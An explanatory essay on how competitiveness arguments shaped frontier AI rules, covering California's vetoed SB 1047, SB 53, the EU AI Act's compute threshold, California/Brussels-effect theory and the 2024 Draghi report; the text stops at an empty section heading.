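# Competitiveness arguments and the weakening of frontier AI rules in California and the European Union

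## Why it matters whether a large market stays strict

California and the European Union both have laws aimed at the most capable AI models. A company that sells worldwide often finds it cheaper to follow one large market's strict rules everywhere than to run its business differently in each place. Political scientists call this spread of strict rules the California effect, or the Brussels effect when the European Union causes it. It lasts only as long as the large market keeps its rules. Since 2024, companies and politicians have warned lawmakers in California and the European Union that strict AI rules will drive away investment and talent and lead to a loss of technological leadership. If lawmakers weaken the rules in response, people elsewhere may lose protection too.

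### Which models the rules cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Lawmakers need a test for identifying these models that a company can apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. They have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

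California's 2025 law SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adapt a model after its main training run. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the law, the model must also have a general range of outputs, adapt to many distinct tasks and be trained on a broad data set.

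The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a model above that threshold is presumed to be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that developers may contest the presumption. The Commission, the EU's executive, may also place a model below the threshold in this category. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as consolidated in July 2026, shows no change to the threshold from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended other parts of the Act that year.

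These numbers count total operations, not operations per second. Ten thousand hypothetical chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days running continuously to reach 10^26 and less than 12 days to reach 10^25. Compute is therefore a fair guide to how much a company has spent. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 put spending by the companies above the threshold at hundreds of millions of dollars. An earlier version of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, paired the same 10^26 threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.

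Compute becomes a poorer guide to danger as algorithms improve, because a later model can stay under the threshold and still do what an earlier model above it could. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 operations as an initial threshold, meant to capture the most advanced models, and states that the set of covered models is expected to change. Even if a legislature leaves its threshold alone, the reach of the rule can change, because more companies cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, while capable small models fall below it.

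### How a large market pulls standards up

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, coined the term "California effect". His prime example, according to *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022), is California's regulation of car emissions. Carmakers that wanted Californian buyers had to build cleaner cars, and other jurisdictions then adopted the standards.

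*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes how a firm that exports to a rich, strictly regulated market comes to lobby for stricter rules at home, often alongside the environmental groups it used to fight. The firm has to meet the strict market's standards to sell there. Once it has paid to do so, it saves money by making one product for every market, because long production runs are cheaper. It also gains if its own government adopts the strict standard, since rivals that never exported must then pay for changes it has already made.

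The opposite fear is a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions lower their standards to attract or keep firms. The classic case is American company law. A corporation can get its charter from any state and do business in all of them, so states competed for chartering revenue by relaxing their requirements, and Delaware won that competition.

Scholars have found less of this racing to weaken rules than critics expected. Vogel and Kagan reviewed the studies available in 2002 and reported that environmental rules had little effect on where firms located, partly because compliance costs were modest for most of them. Later work on cars suggests that trade can raise standards. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, examined 129 countries and concluded that emission standards spread because governments wanted their industries to stay competitive in strict import markets.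 *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* likewise found evidence consistent with developing countries tightening their standards when they export cars and parts to stricter countries. The effect looks much weaker outside cars. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, used American states' overall spending on pollution abatement from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California.

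The difference comes largely from what a rule regulates. A product standard applies to the thing sold, so a customs officer can turn away a car that fails it. A process standard applies to how the thing is made. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, whom Vogel and Kagan cite, observed that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one, so the buyer's country has little influence over which furnace is used.

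A duty to test a frontier AI model for dangerous abilities, or to write a safety framework (a developer's account of how it assesses and limits severe risks), concerns the developer's process. But the EU attaches such duties to placing a model on its market, which gives it leverage over developers that a steel importer lacks over steelmakers.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, turned the California effect into a general theory. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, names five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rules become the world's without any treaty:

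- The jurisdiction has a large domestic market, so that firms lose more by leaving it than by adjusting.
- It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise to write rules and the power to punish breaches.
- It prefers strict rules and has the political will to adopt them.
- It regulates inelastic targets, above all consumers, who will not move abroad to escape a rule. Capital will.
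- The firm's conduct is non-divisible: it would be impossible or uneconomic to keep different standards in different markets.

Market size varies by industry as well as by economy. Bradford's example is the EU's directive on scrapped cars, which changed Korean and Japanese manufacturing but hardly affected American carmakers, because they sold almost no cars in Europe.

Frontier models meet the last condition fairly well. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and it would make little sense to test that model carefully only for European users. Anyone in the world can read a document published to satisfy one regulator. Access is easier to divide, since a developer can delay a launch in one region or skip the region entirely, which makes its threats to do so somewhat credible.

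Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that Bradford mistakes compliance for approval. They argue that Meta, which earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has paid heavily for breaking European privacy law, complies because not complying is expensive. Bradford's 2014 article says much the same about firms, which it describes as often preferring another rule and adjusting reluctantly. If the objection is right about motives, lawmakers can expect companies that comply because of cost to stop when the cost of not complying falls.

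### The condition that can lapse

Most of Bradford's conditions change slowly. Europe will not lose its consumers in one parliamentary term, for example. But the preference for strict rules can disappear much faster, and the theory takes that preference as given. Vogel and Kagan report the political scientist Miles Kahler's criticism that the California effect assumes larger markets want stricter regulation. The United States has at times preferred lax standards in finance and telecommunications, partly because of its own firms' influence, and those standards also spread abroad.

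The United States also shows that a large market can lose its preference for strict rules. According to Bradford, it set the global norms for consumer and environmental protection until the 1980s, and European firms adjusted to them. The roles then reversed in about 1990, according to the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics. After that, American politics polarised over regulation while European support for it grew, although the American market stayed just as attractive. Bradford expected any limit on the EU's influence to come from inside the EU too. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she still listed political will as a condition separate from market size and capacity.

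Beth Simmons, in an essay that Vogel and Kagan summarise, argues that powerful jurisdictions seldom retract rules they believe serve them merely because others decline to copy them. But Vogel and Kagan also describe a "political drag effect", in which governments may offer less protection than their citizens want because they fear losing competitiveness, even when the fear is unfounded. Studies of where firms locate therefore cannot settle how likely a large market is to back down under competitive pressure, because a warning about lost investment can sway a legislature even if it is false.

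California itself once weakened a strict rule for carmakers. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, required zero-emission vehicles, which then meant battery cars, to make up a fixed share of the vehicles that large carmakers produced for sale in the state. The share was two per cent for 1998 to 2000, five per cent for 2001 and 2002, and ten per cent from 2003. In March 1996 the Board cancelled the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the ten per cent quota.

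In return, seven carmakers accepted binding agreements, described in the California Air Resources Board's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*. They would put up to 3,750 cars with advanced batteries on the state's roads and, from 2001, sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide, three years before federal law would have required it. If a company broke its agreement, it would owe heavy damages and the Board could bring back the two per cent quota.

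Accounts differ on whether this was a surrender to industry. The California Air Resources Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* attributes the decision to the state of battery technology. An expert panel thought that advanced batteries would reach the market only in 2000 or 2001, and the Board feared that disappointing early cars would put buyers off for years. It calculated that even the most promising factory would supply fewer than half of the roughly 50,000 vehicles that the quota required in 2001. Some commenters alleged that carmakers and oil companies had run a covert campaign to discredit electric cars, and the Board replied that it had based its decision on the technology. The record shows that a large market gave way after its industry said it could not comply, but it contains little evidence that fear of losing investment was the reason. The motives for a retreat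 from AI rules should be judged with the same care.

California's retreat spread to New York. New York had copied California's quotas in 1992 under a clause of the federal Clean Air Act that lets other states adopt car standards only if they are identical to California's. When California dropped its early quotas, New York tried to keep them, and the manufacturers sued. In August 1998 a federal appeals court ruled for the manufacturers in *American Automobile Manufacturers Association v. Cahill*, which FindLaw reprints. The judges held that a quota California no longer enforced was no longer a "California standard", so federal law overrode New York's copy. They also held that New York could not adopt the carmakers' agreements instead. No federal statute ties other states' AI rules to California's in this way, so a weaker AI rule would have to spread through companies' decisions or through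 imitation.

### When a threat to leave is credible

A developer that dislikes a proposed rule can warn that it will withdraw its products or move its operations. Some simple arithmetic, using invented figures, shows which of these warnings a legislature should believe.

Suppose a developer earns a profit of $400 million a year in a large market, before the cost of a new rule. If it left, it could use some of the staff and computing power to earn $40 million more elsewhere, so it would lose $360 million a year. Complying with the rule costs $60 million a year in tests, staff and paperwork, so the developer is better off staying. A threat to leave would be credible only if the rule cost it more than $360 million a year.

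| Invented case | Yearly loss from leaving | Yearly cost of the rule | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large market | $360 million | $60 million | Stay and comply |
| Small market, a tenth the size | $36 million | $60 million | Leave |
| One minor product in the large market | $20 million | $30 million | Withhold that product |
| Large market, with new legal liability that the developer values at $320 million a year | $360 million | $380 million | Leave |

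The California effect needs a large market because a small one cannot safely dismiss a developer's threat to leave. For a jurisdiction like the EU, the third row is the more realistic danger, since a company that would never abandon the whole market may well hold back one feature. The fourth row shows why developers may fight liability harder than publication duties. The cost of publishing is predictable, but open-ended exposure to lawsuits could in principle outweigh the profit from a whole market.

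A developer's threat to leave a market is weaker if another large market already requires the same tests, because the developer would have to pay for them anyway. Leaving might save only $5 million of local paperwork. But the developer has an incentive to overstate its costs and legislators rarely see the real figures, so they may still give in to a threat that would not make financial sense to carry out.

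Suppose instead that the company moves its headquarters, at a one-time cost of $50 million. If the rule applies to every developer that sells in the market, the company still owes its $60 million a year, because its customers have not moved. If the rule applies only to developers with offices in the jurisdiction, the move removes the whole cost and pays for itself in ten months. Bradford calls the first kind of target inelastic and the second elastic. A legislature that ties duties to sales prevents companies from avoiding them by moving, but it may still lose jobs and tax revenue if the company leaves anyway. That risk is greater for California, where engineers are part of what makes the place valuable to developers, than for a jurisdiction that mainly supplies customers.

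The same arithmetic explains how a weakened rule spreads. Suppose the large market requires certain safeguards, and running them in the rest of the world costs the developer $10 million a year, while maintaining a second version of the model without them would cost $25 million. The developer therefore sells the safeguarded model everywhere, and people in countries with no AI law benefit. If the large market then drops the requirement, the developer can remove the safeguards from its single version, and every customer loses them at once. The developer might still keep them to protect its reputation. If a second large market still requires them, that market's rule becomes the world's standard, so two strict markets are safer than one unless both weaken their rules together.

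### What counts as weakening

A rule's stringency is how demanding it is, and no single number is enough to measure it. The economists Dechezleprêtre and Sato, writing about environmental policy, warn that stringency is hard to compare across different forms of regulation and enforcement. For frontier AI, it helps to look at seven dimensions separately.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a fall |
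|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models and developers the rule binds | Raising the compute threshold |
| Duty | What a developer must do | Replacing a duty to make a model safe with a duty to disclose |
| Verification | Who checks compliance | Dropping an audit by an independent body |
| Liability | Who can hold a developer responsible for harm | Removing a right to sue |
| Sanction | The penalty for a breach | Lowering the maximum fine |
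| Timing | When the duties begin | Postponing the start date |
| Enforcement capacity | The regulator's staff, money and powers | Giving an office new duties and no budget |

Dilution is a fall on one or more of these. Changes to a rule often lower some and raise others, and then "redesign" may be the fairer word. California's 1996 bargain was a mixed change. It plainly cut the quotas for electric cars, but the cleaner petrol cars sold nationally were supposed to make up for the smog that the lost quotas would have prevented. Whether such a change counts as a weakening depends on which of the rule's purposes one considers.

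A delay weakens a rule only in its timing. The duty still takes effect on the new date unless regulators change it again, as they did in California. The Board had kept its ten per cent requirement for 2003, but in 2001 it modified the programme so that carmakers had to produce between 4,450 and 15,450 vehicles starting in 2003, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026). The old five per cent quota alone would have required far more, about 50,000 in 2001.

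Non-enforcement weakens a rule without changing its text, so reading the statute won't reveal it. The regulator lacks the staff or the will to open cases, and companies learn that they can ignore the rule. Non-enforcement also takes time to confirm, because an office that has opened no cases after three months may simply be new.

Whether a rule has been weakened depends on whether it is compared with an earlier proposal, the enacted text, or what the regulator actually enforces. SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047, so California weakened its approach relative to that earlier proposal. But SB 1047 never became law, and California had no frontier AI law of this kind before SB 53.

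Weakening an enacted law is more serious than passing a weaker version of a bill. A bill has not yet led any company to change its conduct, protected any citizen or influenced any foreign market. Sponsors also tend to ask for more than they expect to get, to leave room to bargain. Cutting an enacted law removes a protection people could count on, penalises the companies that prepared early, and shows other companies that lobbying can still work after the vote. A law whose duties have not yet begun falls in between. California's quotas were in this position in 1996, when no carmaker had yet missed a target but battery firms had already invested because of the rule.

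The proposal baseline is still useful. Vogel and Kagan note how hard it is to say how strict a country's standards would be without the fear of losing competitiveness, since nobody can observe the rules that lawmakers didn't write because of that fear. A bill that a legislature passes and a governor then vetoes comes close to providing that evidence. It shows what a majority was willing to require, and researchers can compare the governor's stated reasons with the lobbying that came before.

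## 2024: SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes, and it had broad support in the California Legislature. According to the official action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30 to 9 the next day. A news report by Ghaffary (2024) gave a different Assembly vote, 41 to 9.

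Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. An override requires two-thirds of the members of each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had passed with 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, and the veto stood.

### What the final bill required

Lawmakers amended SB 1047 ten times, so descriptions written at different stages conflict. The version that both houses passed is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It kept the earlier version's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, calculated at average cloud prices when training began. It called models above these thresholds "covered models".

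The bill covered only models that exceeded both thresholds. At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halved, the same run would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer cover it. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, but the dollar threshold would rise only with inflation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the most advanced models in June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of the threshold compute, so legislators knew of no existing model that the bill would cover.

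Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

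Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown. This meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets, confidential information and anything that might endanger the public.

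Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model, or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. This prohibition was the bill's strictest duty. Under a law that only requires companies to publish their safety plans, a company can release a dangerous model as long as it describes the model accurately. SB 1047 would not have required an official to approve a release in advance. The company would have judged the risk itself, and a court might later have decided whether it had taken reasonable care.

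From 1 January 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to identify their customers.

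The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, far less than the $500 million of damage in the bill's definition of critical harm. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. A court could order a developer to stop a violation before anyone was harmed.

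Under the bill, developers could not stop employees from reporting violations to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against those who did. The protection also covered contractors, and warnings about dangerous models that fell below the bill's thresholds.

### The amendments

The June version came out of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had tightened some parts of the bill and eased others. Until then, the bill would have let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying that a planned model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that a developer had to certify this before training, when only training could reveal whether it was true. The committee removed the exemption, so the full duties applied to every model above the threshold, and made audits compulsory.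 To reassure people who build on freely available models, it limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled.

The biggest concessions to industry came on 15 August, when the bill passed the Assembly's appropriations committee. The table compares the June version with the one both houses passed.

| Dimension | June 2024 | Version passed in August | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations counts as a developer | The fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | Narrower |
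| Duty | Give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Take "reasonable care" | Looser |
| Duty | Send the safety protocol to a state office | Publish the protocol and the audit report, with redactions | Stricter |
| Verification | From 2028, an auditor's certificate before release | From 2026, a yearly audit and no certificate | Earlier, but no longer a condition of release |
| Sanction | Civil penalties for violations, whether or not harm follows | Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Looser |
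| Enforcement capacity | A new Frontier Model Division, paid for by fees | An existing agency, overseen by a board of nine | Looser |

The August amendments also removed the threat of a perjury charge against executives who signed false certificates.

Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the AI model Claude, had asked for some of the most important changes. On 23 July its policy lead Hank Dempsey proposed that the state hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of enforcing the rules before any harm occurred, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes a statement in which Wiener said that the amendments took account of these concerns but did not include everything the company wanted. Anthropic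 (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal.

Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains other changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He attributes the end of the Frontier Model Division to complaints about too much bureaucracy. He describes the $10 million condition as protection for open-source developers, and the removal of a rule on uniform pricing as a response to start-ups and larger companies. He presents the whole package as a way to address the concerns of people who wanted to protect California's "thriving and competitive AI ecosystem". Assembly member Buffy Wicks, to whom Dempsey had written, told the Los Angeles Times that many lawmakers wanted guardrails that would not stifle innovation and economic growth.

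The amendments did not satisfy everyone they were supposed to help. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill, saying the changes appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers.

### Warnings about lost leadership

OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, opposed the bill even after the amendments. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) warned that SB 1047 would threaten California's growth, slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The letter contained no estimate of compliance costs or of how many people might leave, and OpenAI did not itself threaten to leave. It quoted a more specific warning from Zoe Lofgren, who represented part of Silicon Valley in Congress. She had written to Wiener on 7 August that companies might incorporate elsewhere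 "or simply not release models in California".

Meta wrote that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA, predicted in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that it would damage innovation, the state's economy and national security. The start-up investor Y Combinator had also criticised the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

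The campaign was unusual because members of Congress took part. On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Politico had suggested that she opposed Wiener because he might run against her daughter to succeed her in Congress. Pelosi said on KQED, a San Francisco radio station, that the matter had nothing to do with elections.

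Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, who both represented Silicon Valley districts, made the fullest congressional argument against the bill in a letter to the Assembly's Speaker after the August amendments (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support such a restrictive law, because the standards and tests the law relied on barely existed. They warned that the United States could lose its lead over China and that open-source work might move to another jurisdiction, and they wanted Congress to make the rules. But they welcomed the whistleblower protections and the new duty to publish safety protocols, so they objected mainly to the duties that went beyond disclosure.

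The bill was hardest to apply to open models. A company such as Meta publishes a model's weights so that anyone can run and modify it. The company cannot recall those copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Under the June version of the bill, the original developer was responsible for a modified copy unless someone else had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute needed to make a covered model.

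The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted whether any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range. It noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to a leaked and possibly unreliable figure. By those figures, a user could alter a model with about one sixty-five-millionth of the text used to train it.

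The final bill required only reasonable care, which eased the problem, but its clause on fine-tuned copies was poorly drafted. Read literally, it made the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap modifications that worried people most. A company deciding whether to publish its weights could not have been sure how a court would read the clause. The warning about open models therefore had more substance than the general warning that engineers would leave.

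### The supporters' replies

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) answered the relocation argument before OpenAI wrote its letter. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they pointed out that the bill would apply to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. They thought it absurd to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety tests. They added that start-ups had little to fear, since few could spend $100 million on training one model.

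The bill's text supports the argument that a company could not have escaped its duties by moving its headquarters. SB 1047 defined a developer by the model it trained and did not exempt developers for being based outside California.

In August, former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) took up the same point in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, calling the fears of an exodus "contrived". They wrote that OpenAI had raised the same fears about the EU's AI Act but had not left. The precedent is useful, but California had more of the industry's workforce to lose than the EU did. Opponents offered no evidence that engineers and founders would leave, though supporters did not rule out that some would.

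Wiener's main reply was that the largest companies had already promised to do most of what the bill required. His office described the bill as a "light touch" measure that turned voluntary commitments into law. If that is right, complying would have added only modest costs, and the companies must have objected largely to facing legal consequences for breaking their promises. OpenAI's letter partly fits this reading, since the company wrote approvingly of the commitments but objected to California enforcing them.

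The best evidence on the bill's cost came from Anthropic, which expected to bear some of it. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. He thought companies like his could manage the compliance burden. He still had reservations about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, how the state would run the audits, and the short deadline for reporting incidents.

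Anthropic had its own interest in the bill. It already had a safety framework of the kind the bill required, so it would have had less to change than a rival without one. Like the exporting carmakers of the California effect, it stood to gain from a rule that bound its competitors. Even so, two San Francisco companies in the same business reached opposite conclusions about the same text, which makes it hard to believe that the bill would have forced frontier developers out of California.

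### What Newsom gave as his reasons

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 chose which models to cover by their cost and computing power rather than by the actual risks of a system (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2024).

Newsom thought that the bill covered too little. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". The objection has some merit. A state agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million cost floor, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the bill until the Legislature acted again. But that is a reason to add smaller models to the law, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too.

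Newsom also thought the bill covered too much. It ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. Regulating by use makes sense for a harm that arises where the system is used, such as an unfair decision about a job applicant. It works less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask the same general-purpose chatbot that other people use for recipes, so developers have to build precautions into the model before anyone knows what a particular user will do with it.

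The governor's complaint was fairer about models that turn out to be harmless. A developer whose tests found no dangerous ability would still have needed a protocol, a shutdown capability and a yearly audit. The exemption the Assembly committee deleted in June might have spared such a developer these requirements, if there had been a workable way to claim it.

In his veto message, Newsom also took positions that the bill's opponents would not have liked. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He rejected the argument that California had no role in addressing national security risks, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. OpenAI and Lofgren had both made federal control central to their case, but Newsom did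 not say in the message that they had persuaded him on that point.

### How much of the veto competitiveness explains

Newsom wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and credited the state's universities, workforce and intellectual freedom. He concluded from this that he had a responsibility to regulate the industry. He later worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", and closed by warning against unnecessarily thwarting the technology's promise. These were general concerns about the drawbacks of regulation, and he wrote nothing about companies leaving, lost investment, open models or China.

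The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, cited the same figure of 32 companies to criticize the veto. Their *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) called it a setback for responsible AI development worldwide because so many of the leading companies were Californian. The concentration of companies that made Newsom cautious would also have extended the law's influence beyond the state, an example of the California effect.

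Some of Newsom's reasoning resembles what the bill's critics had sent him. A coalition of technology and business groups complained in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", which is close to his main objection. Lofgren and Eshoo had written that the bill lacked a sound basis in evidence, and Newsom asked for rules grounded in "empirical evidence and science". Lofgren repeated the point when she welcomed the veto in a statement from House Science Committee Democrats (2024). The resemblance suggests that the critics influenced him, though he could have reached the same view without them. These arguments concerned the bill's design, and he did not repeat the warnings about relocation that came with them.

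Before the decision, KQED reported signs that industry pressure might prevail, and noted that Newsom had recently signed an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia and seemed to be warming to AI. This makes it plausible that he weighed the industry's interests, as most governors of California would, but it doesn't show that any company's threat changed his mind. In the month before the veto, he also signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, so he was willing to regulate the industry in some ways.

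In 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them but asks much less of their developers. If that kind of threshold had been his decisive objection to SB 1047 in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. He may have changed his mind, but the simpler explanation is that he could accept a threshold when the duties attached to it were light, and that he objected to the burden SB 1047 would have placed on California's largest AI companies.

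That would probably make competitiveness one of the governor's reasons for the veto, but the evidence is indirect. The evidence that he believed companies would leave is weaker still. The August amendments are a clearer case, because a company named the provisions it disliked, the bill's author removed or softened several of them, and one of the bill's sponsors said the changes were partly meant to protect a competitive industry.

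## September 2024 to early 2025: the Draghi report and the competitiveness argument

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the EU also received a warning about regulation and lost leadership. It came in a report on Europe's economy by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had requested the report a year earlier. It contained hundreds of pages of figures, but few of them concerned the cost of AI rules. The Commission based its programme for the next five years on Draghi's analysis.

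### Draghi's diagnosis

The first volume of *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) sets out a strategy for the whole economy. At 2015 prices, the gap in output between the EU and the United States grew from just over 15 per cent in 2002 to 30 per cent in 2023. Lower productivity in the EU accounts for about 70 per cent of the gap in output per person, and the technology sector accounts for most of the gap in productivity.

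Draghi traces Europe's weakness in technology to an industrial structure that has barely changed in twenty years. Carmakers have dominated European research spending throughout that time, while in the United States the lead passed from car and drug companies to software and hardware companies and then to digital ones. Because Europe invests in mature industries, it produces few new companies, so investors have little new to invest in.

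The figures on AI are mostly in the second volume, Part B of *The future of European competitiveness* (2024).

| Measure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital invested in AI, 2023 | $8 billion | $68 billion | $15 billion |
| Share of funding for the leading AI start-ups | 6% | 61% | 17% |
| Share of research spending by leading software and internet companies | 7% | 71% | 15% |

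American developers had also built 73 per cent of the foundation models released since 2017, and Chinese developers had built 15 per cent. Foundation models are general-purpose models that other products run on.

Draghi names three barriers to innovation in AI, cloud services and quantum computing. The first is capital, because Europe lacks large pension funds and a single capital market. The second is a shortage of skills. The EU has 203 information technology graduates per million inhabitants, against 335 in the United States, and many of its best people leave for better jobs. The third is the fragmented Single Market, where a growing company faces different rules in each member state. European companies also pay two to three times the American price for electricity, which makes data centres more expensive to run.

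Regulation is therefore part of the third barrier, mainly because 27 countries apply different rules. Draghi also criticises EU-wide laws. He counts around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He cites the AI Act's extra requirements for models above a compute threshold as one example of excessive caution, and notes that some leading models already exceed that threshold. He also warns that the Act overlaps with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

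Draghi argues that the EU faces "an unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards imposed in advance and lighter rules that promote investment, but he also says the lighter rules should come "without lowering consumer standards". These two statements are hard to reconcile, because if the trade-off is real, lighter rules will leave someone less protected. Some changes, such as removing a duplicate form, may not reduce anyone's protection, but they don't involve a trade-off.

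Draghi never calculates how much of the AI gap comes from regulation. He acknowledges that nobody has a comparable measure of total regulatory burden across the world, so he relies partly on surveys. In one, 61 per cent of EU companies called regulation an obstacle to long-term investment. But around 60 per cent of European companies also called energy prices a major impediment, so companies did not single out regulation. He also counts about 13,000 EU acts since 2019, compared with about 3,500 US federal laws and 2,000 resolutions. The EU total includes 5,713 implementing acts, which are often technical measures like those American agencies issue without a vote in Congress.

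Draghi's recommendations for AI are milder than his criticism. Of his three proposals on computing and AI, two would expand public computing power and fund AI models for industries such as cars and health care. The third would harmonise the "sandboxes" in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, simplify the GDPR, remove its overlaps with the AI Act and review the main AI rules regularly, for example every three years. None of the three would exempt frontier models from the Act or raise the compute threshold. Draghi was blunter when he spoke about the report. According to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024), he reserved his most pointed criticism for the GDPR and the AI Act.

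### From report to programme

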